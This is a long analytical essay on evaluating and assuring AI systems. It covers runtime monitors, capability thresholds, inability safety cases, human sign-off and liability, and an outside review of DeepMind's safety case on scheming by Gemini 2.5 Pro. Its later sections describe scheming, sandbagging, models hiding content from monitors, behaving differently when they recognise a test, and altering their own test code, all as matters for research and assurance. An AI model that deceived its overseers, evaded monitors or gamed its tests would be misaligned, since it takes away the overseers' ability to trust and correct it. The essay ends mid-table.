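Suppose a neural network steers a drone through a warehouse at 20 metres per second. The backup controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to engage. The drone travels 10 metres during that delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The engineers add 5 metres for sensor error and the interval between checks, so the monitor switches to the brakes whenever a wall is within 55 metres. The engineers need to verify the monitor, the brakes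 and the switch between them, but they don't need to understand why the neural network flew towards the wall.

Here, an automatic safeguard replaces human judgement, and nobody has to approve the switch or read an alert for it to work. A person who took two seconds to react would need 80 metres to stop the drone, before any margin for error, and would gain nothing by deliberating. The safeguard can replace a person because the monitor can measure the danger directly and braking is safe in every situation where the monitor might trigger it.

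That second condition is easy to get wrong. At the English reactor that Leveson described, freezing the controls would have been a harmless fallback at most times, but not immediately after the catalyst had entered.

Medicine has no simple controller that can diagnose a bleed, but the hospital could still use the principle. Its monitor could switch the tool off when it detected a drop in performance, and return the scans to a queue in order of arrival. The unread mailbox would then have mattered much less. This would fail if the hospital had reduced its night staff because the tool was sorting the scans, since the old queue would no longer be safe. Someone would also have to decide when to switch the tool back on.

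### Capability thresholds and the decisions behind every method

A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. The developer chooses the ability, the level and the response, then tests whether each new model reaches that level.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. Early tests of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out that it was Critical, so the company expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit a model at that level. OpenAI (2026) reported at the launch that it had since concluded GPT-6 Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It still released the model broadly, though the threshold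 changed the conditions of release.

Every one of these methods needs decisions that it cannot produce.

| Method | Intended use | Acceptable error | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | Which patients and scanners the test must represent | The highest tolerable miss rate | Someone restricts or rejects the tool |
| Adversarial testing | Which attackers and accidents to imitate | How hard an attack must be before the risk is tolerable | Someone repairs the weakness or delays release |
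| Formal verification | Which inputs and property the proof covers | The limit that the output must respect | Someone redesigns the system or narrows its use |
| Runtime monitor | Where the backup is safe | The margin at which control switches | The switch is automatic, but someone decides when to resume |
| Capability threshold | Which harms the ability could cause | The level that triggers safeguards | Someone adds the safeguards or withholds the model |

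Evaluators often leave these decisions to others. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, describes a draft NIST framework that helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives, which they have to supply. Supporters of technical evaluation can reasonably reply that people make these decisions better in advance, in public and without an approaching launch date than case by case.

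### An inability argument, step by step

An inability argument concludes that a system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, sets out how a developer could make this argument about cyberattacks. The researchers chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument, and the one developers mostly relied on at the time.

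The template starts from the claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides attacks into conventional ones, which it can list and test for, and novel ones, which it can't. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the AI to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the least demanding risk models first, reasoning that an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder.

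Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer picks a proxy task. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A program can mark the result by checking whether the player has the string.

The developer then needs a pass mark. Suppose that, out of 20 exercises, non-experts with only a web search solve 3 on average and apprentices solve 10. The developer might set the limit at 7, to leave a margin. If non-experts who use the AI solve 4, the result is under the limit. (These numbers are invented.)

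To get from "4 out of 20" back to "no unacceptable risk", the developer has to defend each step in reverse:

1. The score reflects what the model can really do. Evaluators must have tried good prompts, added tools and trained the model further on similar tasks. They must also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.
2. The exercises and the pass mark are good predictors of success against real infrastructure.
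3. The chosen risk models include the easiest ways to cause serious harm.
4. If a novel kind of attack appears after release, the developer will notice it, revise the argument and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

Only the first two steps are mainly about testing. The fourth is a claim about an organisation, and Goemans's team lists two defeaters for it, meaning specific doubts that would undermine the claim if true: harm could happen faster than anyone can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. A third defeater, which concerns the tests, is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Goemans's team proposes outside review of the tasks to support that step.

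The template also relies on an acceptable level of risk that is set outside it. Goemans and colleagues call setting this level a normative exercise, because it means weighing the risks against the benefits. They use a qualitative standard because they think a numerical one would suggest more rigour than the methods could deliver.

### What newer models have done to inability arguments

For the most capable models, the cyber version of this argument no longer holds. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had compromised the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks, without human help. The network had stronger security than an earlier range that an AI model first completed in April, and its designers had not planted a way in.

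*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. But switching off the safeguards is the right way to test a claim that a model lacks a capability, since that claim is supposed to hold without them. A developer could hardly claim that a model with the skills shown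 in this test wouldn't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

Developers of such models need a different argument, and Goemans and colleagues name two. A control argument is that safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could do otherwise. Evaluators can test safeguards, but a control argument also requires the safeguards to stay on, which depends partly on people.

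The result supports technical evaluation in one way, because only a test could have revealed the change so clearly, but it also shows how quickly a reassuring test can go out of date. The hospital's scan tool, by contrast, clearly can't attack a network. Its main danger is doing its intended job badly, so performance testing and monitoring are more useful than proof that it can't do something harmful.

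### Proposals to regulate by measurement

Several developers now want measured capability to determine what they may release or build. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared powerful AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties, on the model of the US Federal Aviation Administration, for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could make the others worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk.

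In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that would apply earlier, during development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that laboratories should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Without those figures, outsiders could not have measured the acceleration so precisely.

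A single number makes a poor common limit, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 700 on a passage. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56, although they predict the passage equally well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

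Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect this but think a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. That is an advantage over sign-off, provided the metric tracks the danger.

Measurement can also cover human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company and check those figures.

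The most detailed of these plans relies heavily on accountability. The plan that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay would require large developers to test their models and hire an independent evaluator. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random to stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Each developer would also have to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety framework, certify every year that it had followed that framework, and protect employees who report concerns.

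The framework offers governments a choice of powers for responding to failed evaluations. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to sue the developer to impose any of these measures, with a faster procedure if catastrophe were imminent.

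## The objection that human sign-off moves blame without adding safety

Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would name the officer primarily accountable for its safety framework. An officer that senior can delay a release or pay for more tests. Most people who sign for AI systems have much less power. A radiologist signs a report that software helped to prepare, and a test driver agrees to take the wheel if a self-driving car gets into trouble. Sceptics argue that such sign-offs do little for patients or pedestrians and mainly protect the organisation and its supplier, because they settle in advance who will be blamed.

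### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the machine by taking the blame. The title reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators but leaves responsibility with the operator. US rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft's operation, although software now does much of the flying. The argument also holds that operators tend to regain control in an emergency, when they have poor information and their skills have faded from disuse. Elish concludes that the nearest human takes the blame for failures they could barely influence, while the technology's reputation doesn't suffer.

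Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, which disabled the autopilot, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The official investigators listed the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

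Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but certification doesn't cover whether the pilot can use that time. If a handover meets the standard and still goes wrong, the failure is officially the pilot's.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking down before the crash, and police believed she was streaming a television show. A person in a moral crumple zone can therefore be at fault, but Elish objects that the driver was blamed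 out of proportion to the control she had.

The human operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the fault. Elish expects crumple zones, in which operators absorb the blame, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents where the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene. A signature can create that impression because it records that someone could have objected.

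These cases do not show how often operators take undeserved blame, or that operators add no safety. Elish accepts that highly automated flying has become much safer overall. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They shut off pumps that the automatic system had started, and part of the core melted. The control room's design misled them, but the accident also shows that a badly informed person can remove automatic protection.

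### How oversight rules can excuse a bad algorithm

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes a related argument about oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies. Green argues that these policies let governments use controversial algorithms on condition that people oversee them, but that people cannot do the oversight expected of them. Experiments on automation bias can partly test this second claim. Green concludes that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms, because they reassure the public without protecting it and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

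One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion was the safeguard, but the judge could not inspect the company's formula. In another example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. Detectives were supposed to treat the software's matches only as leads to check, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation.

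Workload sometimes hinders human oversight. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The last step of Green's argument needs more evidence than the others. Overseers who catch only a tenth of an algorithm's errors are still better than none, unless the promise of oversight led the agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected or to skip tests it would otherwise have run. The two cases show that officials relied on human judgement as a defence, but not what they would have done without that defence.

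### Liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that doctors could draw away unwanted legal liability as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".

The objection's first premise is that clinicians have little influence over how an AI system reaches its recommendation, but NHS England's guidance requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Developers have a commercial reason to like this arrangement, since a tool that only supports a clinician's decision is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one that makes a diagnosis.

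The second premise is that the clinician is the easiest person to sue. In England and Wales, a claim against the developer would normally require proof of a defect in opaque software. The relevant 1987 law appears not to cover software supplied without hardware, and its test for defects applies to the product as supplied, regardless of later updates. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and vicarious liability makes the employer pay. Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians will absorb liability that everyone involved in designing, buying and running the system should share.

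Who is liable matters even when the employer pays, because the employer pays only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) add, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally, and that a developer who escapes liability has little reason to make a system safer than profit requires.

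Lawton and colleagues predict how legal claims would be decided, but they cite no judgment against a clinician who relied on AI. Even if they are right that sign-off moves blame, the clinician's check may also prevent harm.

### The clinician's dilemma

Smith and colleagues describe how an AI system can leave a clinician with no safe choice. The developer warns that the system makes mistakes, so the clinician has to check it, but also sells it as able to find things clinicians cannot. If the clinician follows a wrong recommendation and the patient suffers, the clinician is at fault. The clinician is also at fault for rejecting a correct recommendation. If the system is opaque, the clinician cannot tell whether a recommendation is right.

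An invented example shows when a check is worth having. A tool that recommends for or against starting insulin is right for 95% of patients. The clinician alone is right for 90%, and the two make their mistakes independently. Among 1,000 patients, they disagree about 140, of whom the tool is right about 95 and the clinician about 45. Both are wrong about another 5, and comparing their opinions would not reveal those errors.

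| What the clinician does when they disagree | Wrong decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Always keeps to his or her own judgement | 100 |
| Always follows the tool | 50 |
| Picks the right side 60% of the time | 61 |
| Picks the right side 80% of the time | 33 |

Always following the tool halves the errors, but then the clinician's check adds nothing. In 45 of the 50 remaining errors, the clinician also abandoned a correct judgement, which would look bad in court. To beat the tool alone, the clinician must choose correctly in more than 95 of the 140 disagreements, or 68%. A clinician who chooses correctly in only 60% makes the system less safe than the tool alone.

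Whether clinicians can reach 68% depends on what knowledge they have that the tool lacks. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), by Habli, Lawton and Porter, discusses a system for treating sepsis. Because hospital records do not capture every way a patient gains or loses fluid, the system could recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much. Smith and colleagues describe an experimental model, never used on patients, that rated people with pneumonia as lower risk if they also had asthma. In its training data, people with both conditions had died less often, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor should recognise that mistake, but might miss it on a busy winter night.

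The dilemma is much harder to escape if the tool has found a pattern that nobody can explain. The clinician could form an independent opinion every time, but Habli and colleagues point out that the tool then adds little. Smith and colleagues accept that their argument would be weaker for systems that produced clear explanations, but they doubt that complex systems ever will, because a full explanation may be too long for anyone to absorb.

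A wrong decision is not automatically negligent. A settled standard for when to rely on AI would give clinicians some protection, but it would not make them better at spotting the AI's errors.

### The responsibility gap

If it is unfair to blame the clinician, there may be nobody left to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control, and that nobody may have that knowledge and control when a machine learns after release.

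*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. A culpability gap exists when many people contributed to an accident but each has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap exists when, for example, a doctor cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient. A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain a decision because a private contractor built the system that made it. An active responsibility gap can arise before any harm occurs, if engineers and managers don't see preventing it as their job or lack the skill or motivation to do so.

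Some philosophers are less worried about gaps in responsibility. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They also warn that a responsibility gap can lead to scapegoating, because people who want someone to blame may pick whoever is closest.

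Their remedy includes a condition called tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system must know enough about what it can and cannot do, understand that they may have to answer for the action, and be able to meet that duty. An organisation fails this condition if the managers who have the technical means to prevent accidents lack the motivation, and its drivers are motivated but lack the skill.

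Responsibility should go to people with the information, authority and real ability to change the outcome, or the organisation should give those it holds responsible whatever they lack. At the invented hospital with the head-scan tool, the vendor knows most about the training data, the board can suspend the tool, and the radiologist sees the individual patient. The radiologist could fairly be asked to confirm by signature that the tool's finding fits this patient's scan, but not that the tool's accuracy has held up over the past six months.

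### Remedies and their costs

Making developers liable would make those who can correct the software pay for its errors. Smith and colleagues argue that developers owe patients a duty of care because they choose to influence treatment and can foresee that their systems will make errors and that clinicians will miss some of them. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. But litigation is slow, and large companies may treat damages as a business expense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that liability does not cover risky conduct that has caused no provable harm.

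Joint accountability would spread the burden. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* proposes that developers and clinicians be jointly accountable for treatment decisions made with AI. Smith and colleagues want them to agree criteria before deployment, divide responsibility after examining each incident, and compensate patients through schemes such as pooled insurance. Nyholm, Lang and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby go further and suggest that the parties volunteer for some responsibility even where they are not strictly to blame. Joint accountability risks recreating the problem of many hands. No single body oversees the whole chain from data collection to treatment, and pooled insurance could weaken each party's incentive to take care unless premiums reflected each party's record.

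Green would place the duty on the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, and obtain public approval before adopting the system. For a hospital, this would shift attention from the radiologist's signature to the board's decisions about staffing and purchasing, and could build on existing roles such as the NHS's clinical safety officers. But it would be expensive, and a small hospital may lack the experts to test the oversight or access to the vendor's data. Public review would also delay good tools as well as bad ones.

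The most radical remedy is to use no system until it is safe without a human to catch its errors. Google's self-driving car project changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver. Its successor, Waymo, now runs driverless taxis. Smith and colleagues think waiting is unlikely to be feasible in medicine, partly because systems need real use to improve. They also object that requiring a system to be error-free would hold it to a higher standard than clinicians. In the insulin example, withholding the tool would mean 50 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients than following it.

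A different design might avoid some of these problems. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the insulin tool could predict the results of each treatment, such as the risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend one, and let the doctor and patient choose. They think clinicians would more readily accept liability for a decision they understood. Smith and colleagues are less hopeful, because a doctor who cannot check how software calculated a probability is in much the same position as one who cannot check a recommendation. The redesign probably helps more with decisions that depend on patients' preferences than with purely factual questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed.

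### Does the objection only condemn bad accountability?

Those who want to settle responsibility first can reply that the objection applies only to badly designed accountability. The pilots lacked clear feedback, the judge could not see the formula, and the clinician cannot question the software. Rosenbacke and colleagues require people to have the information, authority, independence and time to refuse, so they would not count any of these cases as control.

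The reply is reasonable up to a point, but it can easily become impossible to refute. If a signer misses a fault, a supporter can always say afterwards that the signer must have lacked time or authority. The claim that well-designed accountability works would then be true by definition, and it would not help a hospital decide whom to appoint.

To make the claim testable, supporters would have to specify the design before anyone knew the results. They could say, for example, that a clinician needs ten minutes per disputed case, the tool's error rates for similar patients, and the power to overrule it without a manager's permission. Researchers could then give clinicians past cases with known answers, including some that the tool got wrong. Half the clinicians would have this time, information and authority, and half would work under ordinary conditions. In each group, only some would have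 to justify their decisions to a senior colleague.

In the insulin example, clinicians would have to judge 68% of disagreements correctly to pass. If they fell short even with every resource, the reply to the objection would be wrong for that tool. If they passed whether or not they had to justify their decisions, their success would be due to the time and information they were given, and accountability would matter mainly as a way of getting hospitals to provide both. Rosenbacke and colleagues' preferred measure, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, could not settle this alone, because it also counts decisions in which a clinician wrongly overrules the tool.

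Even a good result would answer only part of the objection. If clinicians need ten minutes per disputed case and hospitals give them two, the sign-offs that hospitals actually collect still move blame without adding safety.

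## Whether test results alone can justify putting a system to use

A hospital can have excellent test results for its software and still give clinicians two minutes for a check that takes ten. The results would be accurate, but they wouldn't show that clinicians have too little time. An assurance case should reveal this problem, because its writer must state everything that has to be true for the system to be safe enough, including what staff will do.

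### How an assurance case works

A hypothetical railway company wants to inspect its track with AI. Cameras under its passenger trains photograph the rails, and software warns the control room when it finds a crack. The company's main claim is that using the tool on one line creates no unacceptable risk of derailment. It divides this into two smaller claims, that the tool finds dangerous cracks and that staff stop trains before they reach one. Its evidence for the first is a test in which the tool found 980 of 1,000 known cracks.

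The company also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Here, it has to explain why the 1,000 cracks in the test resemble the ones on its own line.

The company then has to look for defeaters, the specific doubts that could undermine its case. Some contradict a claim directly, as when the tool misses a crack that later breaks a rail. Others remove the reason to believe a claim without showing that it is false. If the testers photographed only dry rails, the tool might still work in the rain, but the company wouldn't know. It could test wet rails, limit its claim to dry weather, or accept the remaining risk openly and explain why.

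The test is product evidence because it concerns the tool itself. Process evidence, such as a record that the version on the trains is the version that passed the test, concerns how people build, test and change the tool. Organisational evidence, such as the control room's rota, concerns the people who have to act.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe and test this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

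DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need situational awareness and stealth to do severe harm. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances, such as which systems monitor it, and stealth is the ability to evade oversight. DeepMind thought that basic situational awareness might be enough but that the model's stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight of employees has historically prevented all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company.

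DeepMind then tested for both abilities, stealth and awareness. In one of the five stealth tests, the model had to do something subversive and hide the evidence. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that a monitoring program would miss it. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file to finish its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and failed most of the awareness tests. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect.

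This is an inability argument, like the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. Barrett's team found much to praise in it. DeepMind set out its reasoning more explicitly than most developers do, released the tests for others to use, and listed several defeaters itself, including that the model might have underperformed deliberately and that DeepMind had compared it with very few people.

### What the outside reviewers found

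Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with them. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to use, to counter a developer's natural wish to confirm that it is.

They also judged the case by the standard for a real release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The model's public documentation cited the case, but DeepMind's safety framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. If DeepMind intended the case only as research, many of the gaps are unfinished work rather than failures.

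The reviewers' most basic complaint was about scope. DeepMind's main claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but its argument covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Gmail.

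It was also unclear what counted as the system. In use, a model works with stored memory, software tools, monitors and people. The reviewers drew a plausible version of the system with eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, an employee might paste a description of the security system into a prompt, so the model would no longer need to discover it. A model that lacks one of the two abilities may therefore still be unsafe, so the reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that both abilities were absent.

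The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were so similar that the reviewers counted all eleven as roughly three.

More tests of the same kind would not have closed the gap. According to the reviewers, systems that could cause severe harm typically have to be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a system passes every test, the number of tests needed to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a target is about three divided by that target. A target of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, and one in a billion requires about three billion. All of these tests would have to resemble real use.

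### Human oversight inside a technical argument

DeepMind's argument about what the model can do relies on how people oversee it, because a model needs exceptional stealth only if its overseers would catch anything less. Barrett's team found no description of who reviews the model's work, who can approve its actions, how quickly anyone can intervene, who they would alert or how they would switch it off.

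The reviewers also challenged the assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both faults got past ordinary controls even though nobody was trying to hide them, so a deliberately hidden fault may not need to be sophisticated to do the same.

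Overseeing an AI may also be harder than overseeing an employee. An AI can work faster and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same error at once. In one of DeepMind's tests, current models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time.

Barrett's team therefore rejected reliance on product evidence alone and described four ways in which it can fail:

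- A developer may change the model after testing it, so that the results belong to a version nobody is using.
- A model that helps to write a company's software might alter the code that tests it.
- Managers under commercial pressure may weaken oversight if nobody has the power to refuse. DeepMind listed this pressure as a defeater but cited no commitment or structure to resist it.
- The people running the tests may lack the skills or the freedom to question them. DeepMind called some of its own pass marks "somewhat arbitrary", which the reviewers think a check on competence should have caught.

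This part of the review relies on established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. It does not measure whether AI developers with better organisational evidence cause less harm. Such evidence can also lack substance, as with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006.

### DeepMind's response

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. The closest thing to one is a new edition of its safety framework, which came out ten days before the review.

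The new edition addresses some of the same problems. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment levels as illustrative and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers a newer model, includes a separate assessment of loss-of-control risks with a section on its key assumptions.

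The framework is less specific about who is responsible. An "appropriate governance function" has to accept the remaining risk before an external release or a high-risk internal use. The three-sentence section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" but doesn't name anyone who holds them. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. Google identifies some of the bodies elsewhere. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) states that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews safety assessments.

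For an assurance case, the company would also have to show that these bodies can refuse a release and enforce the refusal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power that no test of a model could have revealed.

Outsiders also depend on the company to publish its test results. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over the late and sparse safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, and that it was keeping its public commitments.

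### Why good behaviour may prove little

Barrett's team raised a problem with the tests that even a better-run company would face. A model that hides a goal during testing can leave the same record as one without that goal. A similar problem appears in the proof about monitors in *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability or treats groups of people differently. They object to using such tests to show that a model has no hidden objectives or would never deceive its overseers. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the test to the claim.

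Evaluators also cannot assume that test results show a system at either its best or its worst. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives examples from Gemini of how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. Sometimes it behaves better, but it may behave worse if it treats the scenario as a puzzle that it should solve by any means.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws now assume checks that outsiders cannot carry out. They compared the access to a model needed to support the claims required by 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They examined seven of these texts in the most detail, and in none did the two kinds of access match throughout. For example, the EU AI Act calls for overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation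 must be. A developer could supply a coloured map of the words that seemed to influence an answer, even if the map did not reflect how the model reached it. The comparison involves considerable judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked the original text of only four of the 21.

### A remedy with more technical evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want governments to state more carefully what behavioural tests can prove, and evaluators to also look inside the model using three methods. The first is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a property, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. The second is activation patching, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to see which ones cause a behaviour. The third is comparing the model before and after safety training, which can show whether the training produced the pattern the evaluators found.

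In one experiment, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. People may still have many false alarms to check. If 100 of every million answers were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real.

Even so, the proposal is awkward for anyone who thinks the answer is mainly to assign responsibility. If Seth and Sankarapu are right, an executive who can stop a release needs better measurement tools at least as much as clearer responsibilities.

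Under Seth and Sankarapu's plan for a trial, an independent body would also set minimum scores that the developer could not negotiate down. Evaluators would repeat the analysis on secure computers and publish the result, pass or fail. They think this is possible now for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They think the full set of methods is not yet feasible for the largest models, because secure computers cannot run them at a reasonable cost.

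They think the most serious objection is that a probe might reliably detect a pattern that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Developers would then have replaced one kind of fragile evidence with another that looks more scientific. They hope that agreement between three different methods will reduce this risk. If the trial fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

A developer could also argue that safeguards would limit the damage even if the model had a hidden goal. This is called a control argument, and it doesn't require showing whether the model has such a goal.

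### The human half of the railway's case

If developers rely on oversight, Barrett and colleagues ask them to explain exactly what it consists of. The railway company can do this for its track-inspection tool by replacing "staff will respond to warnings" with five checkable claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
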